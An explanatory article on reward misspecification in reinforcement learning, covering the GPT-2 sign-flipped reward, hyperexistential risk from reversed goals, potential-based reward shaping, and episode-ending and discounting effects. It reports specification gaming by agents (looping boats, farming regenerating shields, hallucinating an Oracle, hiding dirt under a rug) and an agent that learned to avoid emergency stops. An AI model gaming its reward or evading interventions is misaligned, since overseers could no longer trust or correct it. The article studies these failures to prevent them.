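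The result is sensitive to β. With the negated reward, offensive text rises to only 11.5% of the output if β is 2, but to 99.6% if β is 0.5. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models for positive sentiment on human ratings, they adjusted β to keep the divergence near 10. At that divergence, a kind of text that made up one in 22,000 of the original model's responses could become the only kind the model writes. If the failed run had the same setting, the penalty would have kept the text fluent but done little to prevent offensive text.

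Matching this mathematics to the accident takes some reconstruction, because the paper describes the bug in words and gives no code. The total reward for a response was

R = r − β·log(π/π_ref).

If the bug simply reversed the signs of both terms, the whole objective was negated and the model should have produced gibberish. The fluent output makes sense if the code negated R as a whole and also separately negated the penalty inside it:

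−(r + β·log(π/π_ref)) = −r − β·log(π/π_ref).

The penalty then changed sign twice and ended up correct, while the reward changed sign once. This reading also fits the researchers' remark that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text". That is true of flipping R, which includes the penalty, but not of flipping r alone. The penalty helped keep the text fluent. In another of their experiments, GPT-2 trained with a correctly signed reward for positive sentiment but no penalty wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

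The harm from a negated reward also depends on what the original reward ranked last. If a checker gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, negating the score makes wrong answers more common but leaves their relative frequencies unchanged, so the model makes more of its ordinary mistakes. The GPT-2 raters had put one kind of text far below everything else, so the reversed training pushed the model toward that text. In 2022, researchers deliberately reversed a toxicity penalty in drug-design software, and the software proposed harmful designs.

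### Can an almost correct goal be worse than an unrelated one?

Two years before the accident, Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) considered the same error in a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what people can do. If the AGI contained an exact description of human values, V, one reversed sign would make it pursue −V and bring about whatever people consider worst. An AGI designed only to make paperclips, the usual example of a goal unrelated to human values, might kill everyone for raw materials, but it would have no reason to make anyone suffer. Yudkowsky calls the risk of an outcome worse than human extinction a *hyperexistential risk*.

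In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik generalizes the idea to a *near miss*, in which developers get an AI's values almost right, but the remaining error leads to an outcome that may be worse than if they had never tried. This can happen because an AI with nearly human values deals with things people care about, such as minds that can be happy or miserable. Tomasik's most extreme case is the reversed sign, where a more precise description of human values makes the outcome worse. In a milder case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong and it creates minds with severe mental illness. These minds would suffer much less intensely than those in the reversed case, because their suffering would be a side effect of the AI's goal.

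Tomasik also gives an everyday example. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email telling Podesta to change his password. A staff member replied that the email was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into the account. The two missing letters reversed the meaning of the reply, whereas either a correct reply or complete nonsense would have prevented the breach.

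The argument matters most to people who want to minimize something that is already far below its possible maximum. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the greatest possible amount of suffering, an AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but one with a reversed sign would cause nearly the maximum. On this simple calculation, the goal does more expected harm than good if the chance of a reversed sign is greater than one in a million. The argument hardly affects someone who cares only about increasing happiness, because a reversed AI could only remove the little happiness that would have existed anyway.

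This calculation assumes the amount of suffering and the purpose of the AI, and it leaves out everything else an aligned AI might achieve. Tomasik calls it simplistic and suspects that concern about suffering is still valuable, at least among people who can research such questions. He is also unsure that near misses are worse overall. An AI with slightly distorted human values might still avoid creating minds in extreme agony, while one that makes paperclips might simulate such minds if doing so helped it make more. The argument also doesn't imply that people should stop trying to align AI. The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries and zero if they succeed perfectly. It peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether current work is before or after that peak.

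### Safeguards against a reversed goal

Ordinary engineering can prevent many sign errors. Tomasik mentions memory that corrects flipped bits, sanity checks, and having independent teams specify the same goal. More unusual proposals are meant to keep a reversed goal from doing much harm even if these precautions fail.

One proposed safeguard is to add a decoy W to the intended objective V, so that the AI's goal becomes U = V + W. Under W, the worst possible outcome is some harmless event, such as, in Yudkowsky's example, the creation of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail, because an AI working correctly would notice that nobody would have any reason to make the papers without W, so the easiest way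 to prevent them would be to leave W out of its successor's goals. A possible fix is to choose an event that nobody cares about but that would occasionally happen anyway, and to give it so little weight that the AI spends almost no effort on preventing it.

Anirandis, a user of the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that a decoy helps only if the entire goal changes sign. If V flips and W does not, the AI still avoids the decoy and pursues the worst outcome for people. The GPT-2 accident makes this objection serious, because the model's total reward had two terms and, judging by the output, only one of them ended up with the wrong sign.

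Another proposal, which Anirandis quotes from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, multiplies the goal by a variable the AI controls. Let U be a measure of how good the world is, from 0 to 1, and let X be some trivial feature that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. The AI should maximize X·U, so it sets X to 1 and makes U as high as possible. If a sign error makes it minimize X·U instead, it sets X to −1 and still makes U as high as possible. The proposal also works if the error negates U alone, since a negative X cancels it. It doesn't help if U adds up several considerations and one of them has the wrong sign.

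Yudkowsky prefers a system that never contains a full description of human values. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved, so it would not need information about which outcomes are worse than death. If it learned from examples, people would give death and anything worse the same label, "bad". Reversing its goal could still be deadly, but would not make it specifically seek outcomes worse than death.

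The four texts in the table illustrate the tradeoff in such a design. Suppose raters treat offensive text as only mildly bad and give it a reward of −1 instead of −5. If the code then negates the reward, offensive text rises to 2.9% of the output, not 62%. But when the code is correct, the model writes offensive text 0.23% of the time, more than fifty times as often as with a reward of −5. Developers would have to accept this increase in every successful run to limit the damage from a rare bug. That may not be worthwhile for a model that writes stories, but the case for it is stronger when the effects of a reversed reward could not be undone.

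### Would the developers notice in time?

OpenAI's account of the accident led Anirandis to ask on LessWrong whether a similar bug in a far more capable system could be catastrophic. Most replies in the discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, were sceptical. One commenter argued that developers would see the problem and turn the system off before it learned enough to stop them. The commenter put the chance at under one in a million that a system starting with no knowledge, and trained on the reverse of its intended objective, would kill everyone before anyone noticed. The commenter had made sign errors many times, and the systems had failed to learn.

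The GPT-2 case only partly supports this reply. The error was obvious to anyone who read a few continuations, and the model couldn't hide it or prevent a correction. But the researchers didn't read any until training was over. The delay did little harm because GPT-2 could only write text, so we can't infer from it what would happen with a system that could do damage within a few hours.

Another commenter in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* argued that a reversed sign is dangerous only if nearly everything else works. The AI would need an accurate description of human values and enough skill to act on it, and a serious bug usually destroys competence too. For instance, a program-writing AI with a reversed reward would write useless code. GPT-2, however, stayed competent, because it had learned to write before the reward training began and the penalty preserved that ability.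 It is much weaker evidence that an AI with a reversed sign would have an accurate description of human values. OpenAI called the output "maximally bad", but it was bad by the standard of raters judging short passages of fiction, and the reward model was far from a full account of what people care about.

The commenter who gave the one-in-a-million figure made an exception for a system that already knows a great deal about the world and then receives its goal as code, which it follows literally. A sign error could be dangerous in such a system, but the commenter doubted that anyone would build AI this way. Language models fall somewhere between the two cases. Like GPT-2, they have considerable abilities before reward training starts, which weakens the argument that people would notice a reversed goal before the system could deceive them. However, reward training changes a model's behaviour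 over many small updates, so developers who check its output during training have a chance to see how it is changing.

Those checks don't cover errors introduced after release. Anirandis came to think that a reversed sign would probably not survive until release, and worried more about systems already in use. An example from Gwern, a writer on AI, prompted this worry. A programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database without updating every program that reads it, and a system that is still learning starts to minimize the measure it should maximize. To catch such an error, someone would have to keep monitoring the system and be able to stop it.

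The participants never agreed on how much attention the problem deserves. One of them first put the probability of catastrophe at roughly one in 3,000, then lowered it to about one in 30,000 after hearing the objections. He or she still wanted developers to take more care, since OpenAI might have caught its bug by spending an extra hour reading the code. The sceptic expected such bugs to happen again without much effect, and feared that warning AI developers about this one would make them take other safety concerns less seriously. None of these probabilities is based on data about how often sign errors occur or how long they last. The accident shows only that a reversed reward can go uncorrected through a full training run at a leading company and leave the model's abilities intact.

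## How do rewards added to speed up learning change the goal?

The reward designers care about may come so rarely that a system learning by trial and error never finds it, so they add a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for intermediate progress. If the extra reward is easier to collect than the real one, the system may learn to collect it instead of doing the task.

### Why rewarding success alone often fails

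Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and the agent gets a reward only for finishing it. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Until its first success, every attempt has a return of 0, so the returns provide no basis for preferring one policy to another.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, describes NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon full of monsters and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily check whether a player has done this, but it happens so rarely that agents learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore usually train them on the game's score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents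 stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

### How a bonus becomes the goal

In the classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding closer to the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

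Suppose an agent on a grid earns +1 for each step towards a target and nothing for a step away. If it goes up, right, down and left, it ends where it began, so it has taken two steps towards the target and two away. Each circle therefore earns +2, and the agent can repeat it forever. Walking straight to a target 10 squares away earns 10 plus a reward for arriving, and then the episode ends. Without discounting, circling eventually earns more than the direct route, however large the finite reward for arriving. With a discount factor of 0.99, endless circling is worth about 50.5 and the step rewards on the direct route about 9.6, so circling earns more unless the reward for arriving is above about 45.

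Penalizing an agent for each step it takes doesn't necessarily stop it from exploiting added rewards. In an example from Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, an agent moves along a row of states with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designers add 3 for each step to the right. A step to the right then yields 2 and a step back yields −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth. If it does this enough times, it collects more reward than it would get for reaching the goal.

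The racing boat mentioned earlier found a similar loop. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for getting around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

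Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, although OpenAI's researchers had not added them. The researchers used the game's own scoring, which works for human players because they already know that the aim is to win the race. The failure also depended on the course. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. A designer could not have seen this from the scoring rule alone.

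In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles between two armies, agents found a way to collect the same reward repeatedly. The designers rewarded them for damaging enemy units, measured in lost hit points or shield points, as a step towards winning. But the units of one alien race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to destroy these units, let the shields recover, and then damaged them again. Destroying a unit with 50 shield points earns those 50 once, but sparing it can earn them many times. In experiments without shaping rewards, agents instead learned to run out of the playing area, which exposed a fault in the simulator.

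A bonus can also reward exploration in general rather than a particular kind of progress. Peter Whidden used one in 2024 to train an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long game in which tens of thousands of actions may pass before an important success. At each step, the program compared the current screen with a store of shrunken screenshots. If none was similar enough, it rewarded the agent and added the new screen to the store. The agent soon left its starting room but stopped in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their random combinations kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by staying there than by travelling to the next town. Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold for novelty, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

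A bonus can go wrong without any loop. In an experiment by Popov and colleagues (2017), a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one turned the red block upside down instead. The arm was rewarded for raising the red block's bottom face, but only when it was not touching the block. Flipping the block left its bottom face about one block's height above the table, just as stacking it would have. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller description would also require the top face to be above the bottom one, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to overlook until someone has seen the flipped block.

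### A form of shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward, and proved that one form is safe. The designers give every state s a number φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually an estimate of how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

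F(s, s′) = γ·φ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ close to 1, the agent gains roughly as much for moving to a more promising state as it loses for going back.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discounting each one as usual:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T·φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

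The first bracket contributes γφ(s₁) and the next contributes −γφ(s₁), so the two cancel. Every later potential except the last cancels in the same way, and the sum telescopes to γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀). If the last state has a potential of 0, the total is −φ(s₀). An episode that never ends has the same total as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γ^T approaches 0.

The policy doesn't affect where the episode starts, so shaping of this form changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. The best policies therefore remain the best. Near-best policies also remain just as close to the best, which makes the result useful even when training stops slightly short of an optimal policy.

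Klassen gives a proof that works one state at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the highest return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − φ(s). Since φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, whichever action was best is still best.

In the grid example, let the potential be minus the distance to the target and let γ be 1. Suppose the agent starts 10 squares away, with the target above it and to its right.

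| Step | Distance afterwards | Reward for progress only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9 | +1 | +1 |
| Right | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| Down | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| Left | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole circle | 10 | +2 | 0 |

Randløv and Alstrøm had left out a penalty for moving away from the goal, and the potential adds it. In Klassen's row of states, a step back would now have a reward of −4 instead of −1, so a round trip would total −2, as it did without the bonus.

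The other cases have similar repairs, at least in principle. For the boat, the potential could be its progress along the course, which is the same before and after a lap of the lagoon. For the StarCraft agents, it could be the negative of the enemy's remaining hit points and shield points, so the agents would lose reward whenever a shield recovered. If the height of the red block's bottom face were a potential, the arm would gain a bonus for turning the block over but lose it at the end of the episode, when the potential returned to 0. The designers would still need to reward a finished stack, since this kind of shaping cannot supply a goal.

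A novelty bonus is harder to fit into this scheme because it depends on everything the agent has seen, not just the current state. Later researchers extended the potential form to such bonuses.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other form of extra reward changes the best policies in some task, so designers cannot guarantee that those policies will stay the same unless they know something about how the environment works or what its reward is. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular tasks. If the agent in the grid earned 1,000 for reaching the target, with a discount factor of 0.99, it would lose far more reward by delaying one step than any progress bonus could make up for, so it would go straight there. But the designers would have to know this about their task, and they add bonuses mostly to tasks they cannot solve themselves.

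Some researchers use "shaping" for any change to a reward, which can obscure the difference between potential-based shaping and arbitrary changes. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) therefore uses the word only for the potential-based form, and warns that arbitrary changes can lead to reward hacking.

### The potential at the end of an episode

The potential of the last state doesn't cancel, and this can undo the guarantee. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with one decision, where one action ends the episode with a reward of 0 and the other ends it with a reward of 100. Suppose the starting state has a potential of 0, the 0-reward ending has a potential of 1,000, and the 100-reward ending has a potential of 10. With γ at 1, the shaped returns are 1,000 and 110, so the agent picks the 0-reward ending. If both endings have a potential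 of 0, the returns are 0 and 100, and the agent picks the 100-reward ending.

Grześ shows that the effect of shaping on a policy's return depends on the potential of each ending, weighted by how often the policy reaches it. Setting all these potentials to 0 removes the effect. Leaving them nonzero can also mislead several agents at once. In a two-player example, a large enough potential on an ending worth −10 creates a new equilibrium, a combination of choices that neither player has a reason to abandon alone.

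Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule also applies when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. In the grid, reaching the target causes no problem, because a distance of 0 gives a potential of 0. But suppose time runs out when the agent is 6 squares away. If the program leaves the potential at −6, an agent that started 10 squares away keeps 4 points of shaping reward for getting closer, while one still 10 squares away keeps none. The bonus has again become a goal, though a mild one. Software can easily get this wrong, because nothing in the environment marks the square where time runs out as special.

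### Choosing a potential that helps

The theorem allows any potential, including one that steers the agent away from the goal. Such a potential doesn't change the best policy, but the agent may take far longer to find it.

In theory, the ideal potential is the best return the agent can get from each state. With this choice, every best action earns a shaped reward of exactly 0 on average and every other action earns less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But anyone who knows these values has already solved the task, so Ng and colleagues used estimates. In one experiment, each move on a grid gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. They estimated the number of moves left by dividing the agent's distance to the goal by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. When the agent also had to collect flags in a fixed order, they based the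 potential on how many flags were left.

Even an ideal potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko gave one to an agent that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid. The agent kept a table estimating how good each action was, and the researchers varied its starting values. When the values all started at 0, the agent learned fast but took a while to settle. When they started at 1 or at −1, it still had not learned a reliable route after 100,000 steps.

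The reason is that the agent compares actions it has tried with the starting values of those it hasn't. Under this potential the best action earns 0. If every untried action starts at 1, even the best action looks worse than the untried ones once the agent has tried it, so the agent keeps trying others. If they start at −1, a poor action that happens to come first can look better than all the untried ones, and the agent repeats it. The agent learned most smoothly when the starting value was just below 0, so that untried actions looked slightly worse than the best ones.

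Discounting can also make a sensible potential misleading at first. If the potential is minus the distance to the target, γ is 0.99 and the agent is 200 squares away, a step towards the target earns 200 − 0.99·199 = 2.99, and a step away earns 200 − 0.99·201 = 1.01. Both rewards are positive, so an agent whose estimates start at 0 may step away first, raise its estimate for that action and step away again. The best policy is still to approach the target, and enough exploration will correct the mistake. Müller and Kudenko note that every continuous potential gives some steps the wrong sign in this way.

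One proposal is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the endings, so that the potentials suit the agent's initial estimates. This can help when rewards are rare. But the potential of an ending must stay at 0, so the constant becomes a large bonus or penalty on the final step. Early in training, a bonus may lead the agent to head for any ending it can reach, while a penalty may lead it to avoid all endings, including the goal.

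### What limited training leaves behind

The theorem concerns the best policy, which training does not always find. In the teaching grid described earlier, the best policy under the reward led to the goal, but the agent kept falling into the +5 pit. An agent trained with harmless shaping can also fail to learn the best policy.

Eric Wiewiora proved an equivalence in 2003 that helps to explain this. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) restates it as follows. An agent with potential-based shaping learns the same policy as an unshaped agent whose estimates start at the values of φ, provided both have the same sequence of experiences. The potential is a first guess about how good each state is. Long training replaces the guess with experience, but short training leaves some of it in place, especially in states the agent has rarely visited. Two agents with the same true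 reward and different potentials can therefore behave differently when training stops, although by the theorem they have the same best policy.

The equivalence assumes that the agents have identical experiences. The paper calls this condition unrealistically strict, because agents with different estimates usually make different choices and so see different things. The equivalence also fails if the potential changes during training, although Müller and Kudenko note that the best policies still stay the same. For large neural networks, the equivalence is more useful as an explanation than as a prediction. A developer who uses potential-based shaping can be confident that the extra reward has not created a new best policy, but still has to test the policy that training produced.

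### Harmless shaping on a faulty reward

Even when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, that policy is best only under the designers' original reward. If that reward is faulty, the agent may only learn to exploit it sooner.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small test of this. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin could vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. Its reward came from a simulated sensor that counted the squares that did not look dirty. Because random exploration seldom led to any reward, Osei added potential-based shaping that drew the agent towards the nearest dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin.

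After 500 episodes, the agent scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but took no dirt to the bin. Across 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that hid all the dirt averaged 24.0, and one that delivered it to the bin averaged 23.9. The shaping rewarded approaching the bin, but, as the theorem guarantees, this could not correct a sensor reward that was as high for hiding dirt as for removing it. Osei trained the agent on a single layout, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens.

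### Rewards from language models

Designing a good shaping reward requires knowledge of the task, and language models have plenty of knowledge about games and other subjects people write about. A language model can write a reward function as code or judge which situations look like progress. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) took the second approach with Motif, a method they tested on the game NetHack. They trained a reward model to reproduce a language model's judgments of progress, then used the reward model's scores to train an agent. The agent's task was to reach the Oracle, a character found between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon.

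Earlier methods had often failed at this, but the new agent succeeded 40% of the time. Dharna and colleagues recount that when the researchers looked at how it played, they found that it stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold. It killed and ate the mold, which in NetHack causes hallucinations that give every monster on the screen a new random appearance at each step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the environment's test counted this as success.

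The flaw was in that test before anyone used a language model, but agents trained with earlier methods had not found it. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that the language model's judgments made their agent better at exploring, so it came across rarer features of the game. Shaping can therefore cause trouble even when it works as intended, because an agent that explores more also finds more of the errors in the original reward.

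As a precaution based on the theorem, developers can ask a language model to write a potential instead of a reward. Ordinary code can then compute the reward as γ·φ(s′) − φ(s), with the potential set to 0 at every ending. A mistake in the model's potential might still slow learning or mislead an agent that trains too briefly, but it could not change which policy is best. This precaution would not have ruled out the yellow mold trick, because the reward for that trick came from the environment's own test.

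## How do episode endings, discounting and reward scaling change the goal?

Besides the reward function, an agent's return depends on when the episode ends, how steeply the discount factor shrinks later rewards, and whether the software rescales rewards before the agent learns from them. Programmers usually choose these settings to make training fast and stable, but changing any of them can change which policy is best.

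### Ending an episode counts as a reward of zero

Suppose a walking robot receives −1 for every step, to make it hurry, and +10 for reaching a goal 50 steps away. The episode also ends if the robot falls. Without discounting, walking to the goal earns −50 + 10 = −40, while falling on the first step earns −1. The best policy is to fall at once, unless the reward for the goal is raised above 49.

The designers never chose a reward for lying on the floor, but the software assigns one. In the standard mathematics, an episode ends when the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves and where every reward is 0. A reward of 0 is better than −1 per step and worse than +1 per step, so the sign of the ordinary rewards can determine whether the agent tries to end the episode or prolong it.

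Adding the same number to every reward can therefore change which policy is best. It makes no difference if all episodes last equally long, because every policy gains the same amount. But suppose the designers add 2 to the reward for each step of the robot's walk, turning −1 into +1. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever is now worth 100 and going to the goal about 46. The best policy no longer makes the robot fall, but it doesn't take the robot to the goal either.

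Designers can use this effect deliberately. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching movements to simulated characters, ended an episode when the character fell. The character then earned nothing for the remaining time, which discouraged falling. The rule also kept the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground. Ending the episode discourages falling only if staying upright earns more than zero. With a reward of −1 per step, the same rule would encourage falling.

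### Learned rewards can have the same bias

The bias can also arise when the rewards come from a learned model. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied adversarial imitation learning, in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. Let D be its estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. Two common rewards, −log(1 − D) and log D, both rise as the agent's actions look more like the expert's. But −log(1 − D) is always positive, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while log D is always negative, which encourages the agent to end it.

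The example has two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second, then to the goal. Another policy steps back from the second state to the first once before reaching the goal. The best possible discriminator between these two policies gives the first move a D of 1/2, the final move 2/3 and the step back 0. With the positive reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44.

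A perfect discriminator would not solve the problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers one that gives a reward of R for each action the expert would take and 0 for any other. In the same small task, the expert's route would earn 1.99·R, while moving back and forth between the first two states forever would earn about 50·R.

The bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5. The agent saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at every step. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the formula rewarded it for not falling, which is a large part of hopping. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same formula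 failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. But early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the clumsy agent, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end episodes early. Kostrikov and colleagues stopped assuming that the absorbing state has a reward of 0. They labeled that state in the discriminator's input and used the discriminator to learn its reward, so the agent gets a higher reward for ending an episode when the expert would have ended it. With this change, the agent learned the robot arm tasks from human demonstrations.

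### When time runs out

Most training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent can start again from another state. This is a cut-off rather than a true ending, and the difference matters to algorithms that learn a *value function*, v(s), which estimates the return from state s onwards. After the agent receives reward r and moves from s to s′, the algorithm shifts its estimate for s towards a target y:

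y = r, if the task truly ended

y = r + γ·v(s′), otherwise, including when time ran out

The term γ·v(s′) estimates the rewards the agent would have gone on to collect, and using such an estimate is called *bootstrapping*. A robot that is still upright when time runs out would have collected more rewards if the episode had continued, but one that has fallen would not.

Suppose a robot earns +1 for each step it stays upright, the discount factor is 0.99, and episodes last 200 steps. If the robot never falls, every state has a true value of 100. But if the code treats the time limit as the end of the task, the return is 86.6 from the first step and 1 from the last, even if the robot's posture is the same at both steps. An agent that can't observe how much time is left learns some average of these conflicting values.

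*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends giving the agent the remaining time as an input if the deadline is part of the task. If the deadline exists only to help training, it recommends bootstrapping when time runs out. The paper demonstrates this on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and episodes last at most three steps.

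| How the code handled the time limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| As a true ending, without showing the agent the remaining time | Head for the nearest goal, even if it is too far to reach |
| As a true ending, with the remaining time as an input | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| As a cut-off, with bootstrapping | Head for the goal worth 50 |

The reward function was the same each time. The first policy suits neither task, because it wastes moves if the deadline is real and settles for the smaller goal if it isn't.

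Pardo and colleagues found similar differences on Hopper. When the agent could see how many of its 300 steps remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This is a good policy if the task stops there, but the robot would fall if the task continued. An agent that couldn't see the remaining time, trained with a discount factor of 1, stayed in place and collected its bonus for being alive. With bootstrapping at the cut-off, an agent trained in episodes of 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

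The gain is often smaller. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported that correct handling raised a walking robot's total reward by roughly 10% to 20%, and that training could succeed without it. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements, especially for two simulated robots that often reached the time limit.

The reverse mistake is to treat a true ending as a cut-off. The target then includes an estimated value for the fallen state. Since the agent never acts from that state, it gets no experience to correct the estimate, and falling may appear to carry little or no penalty. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) lists missing or wrongly detected endings as a separate type of fault.

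The distinction also affects what a system learns when a person interrupts it. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could trigger an emergency stop while an agent was working. In one experiment, the researchers gave no reward or penalty for a stop but treated it as a true ending, so the agent lost everything it could have earned afterwards. Even without an explicit penalty, the agent learned to avoid interventions. But it no longer followed the earlier policy it was supposed to stay close to, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers therefore treat an emergency stop as a cut-off.

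### The humanoid that moved on its hips

A rule for ending episodes can also impose a requirement that isn't in the reward. In a standard test, a simulated humanoid must move forward as fast as possible, and the trial ends if its torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues explain that ending the trial early saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without this rule, if a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the ground for the rest of the episode, the penalties for wasted energy lower the return that follows its good steps.

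In 2024, Batra and colleagues removed the height rule. They were looking for many different ways of walking, so their algorithm rewarded new behaviour and classified each gait by the share of time each foot touched the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, so its feet hardly touched the ground. The researchers had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground the whole time.

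The height rule had been keeping the humanoid upright, although its purpose was to make training more efficient. The algorithm was searching for variety, so the case doesn't show that ordinary training would find the same gait. Batra and colleagues wanted to see unusual gaits, so the result wasn't a failure for them. But a team that removed the rule to simplify its code, and still expected the robot to walk, would have deleted part of its specification.

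### Discounting decides how far ahead the agent looks

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 after 100 steps is worth 10·0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.66, while a reward of 4 after one step is worth 3.96. An agent that can have only one of them should take the 4. It should wait for the 10 only if it arrives within 92 steps.

Designers often choose a discount factor below 1 because it keeps the return finite in a task that never ends and can make training more stable, not because they care less about later rewards. In Pardo and colleagues' experiments, agents that weren't given the time remaining often did far worse with a factor of 1 than with 0.99.

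The effect of the discount factor also depends on how often the agent acts. At 0.99, a reward loses half its value for every 69 steps of delay. For a robot that makes 10 decisions per second, that is about 7 seconds. If an engineer raises the rate to 100 decisions per second without adjusting the discount factor, the same loss takes 0.7 seconds, so the robot gives much less weight to later rewards even though its reward function is the same.

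Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan a test called Treasure Grid in which they deliberately set the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. The grid has 36 squares, with large treasures worth +10 and small ones worth +1. With the wrong factor, a large treasure is worth less than a small one if it is two steps further away, since 10·0.3² is 0.9. It would have to be 230 steps further away for this to happen with the correct factor. The researchers have not yet run the test, so these figures show how the error changes the objective, not how trained agents respond.

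### Scaling and clipping rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, but it can stop an agent from learning. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), a standard algorithm scored 0.99 on a simple game called Catch with ordinary rewards, but almost 0 when the rewards were 1,000 times larger or smaller. A method that automatically adjusts to the scale restored the score for the large rewards but not for the small ones. If the objective has a second term, scaling the reward alone does change the goal. In language model training, for instance, doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the weight of the KL penalty.

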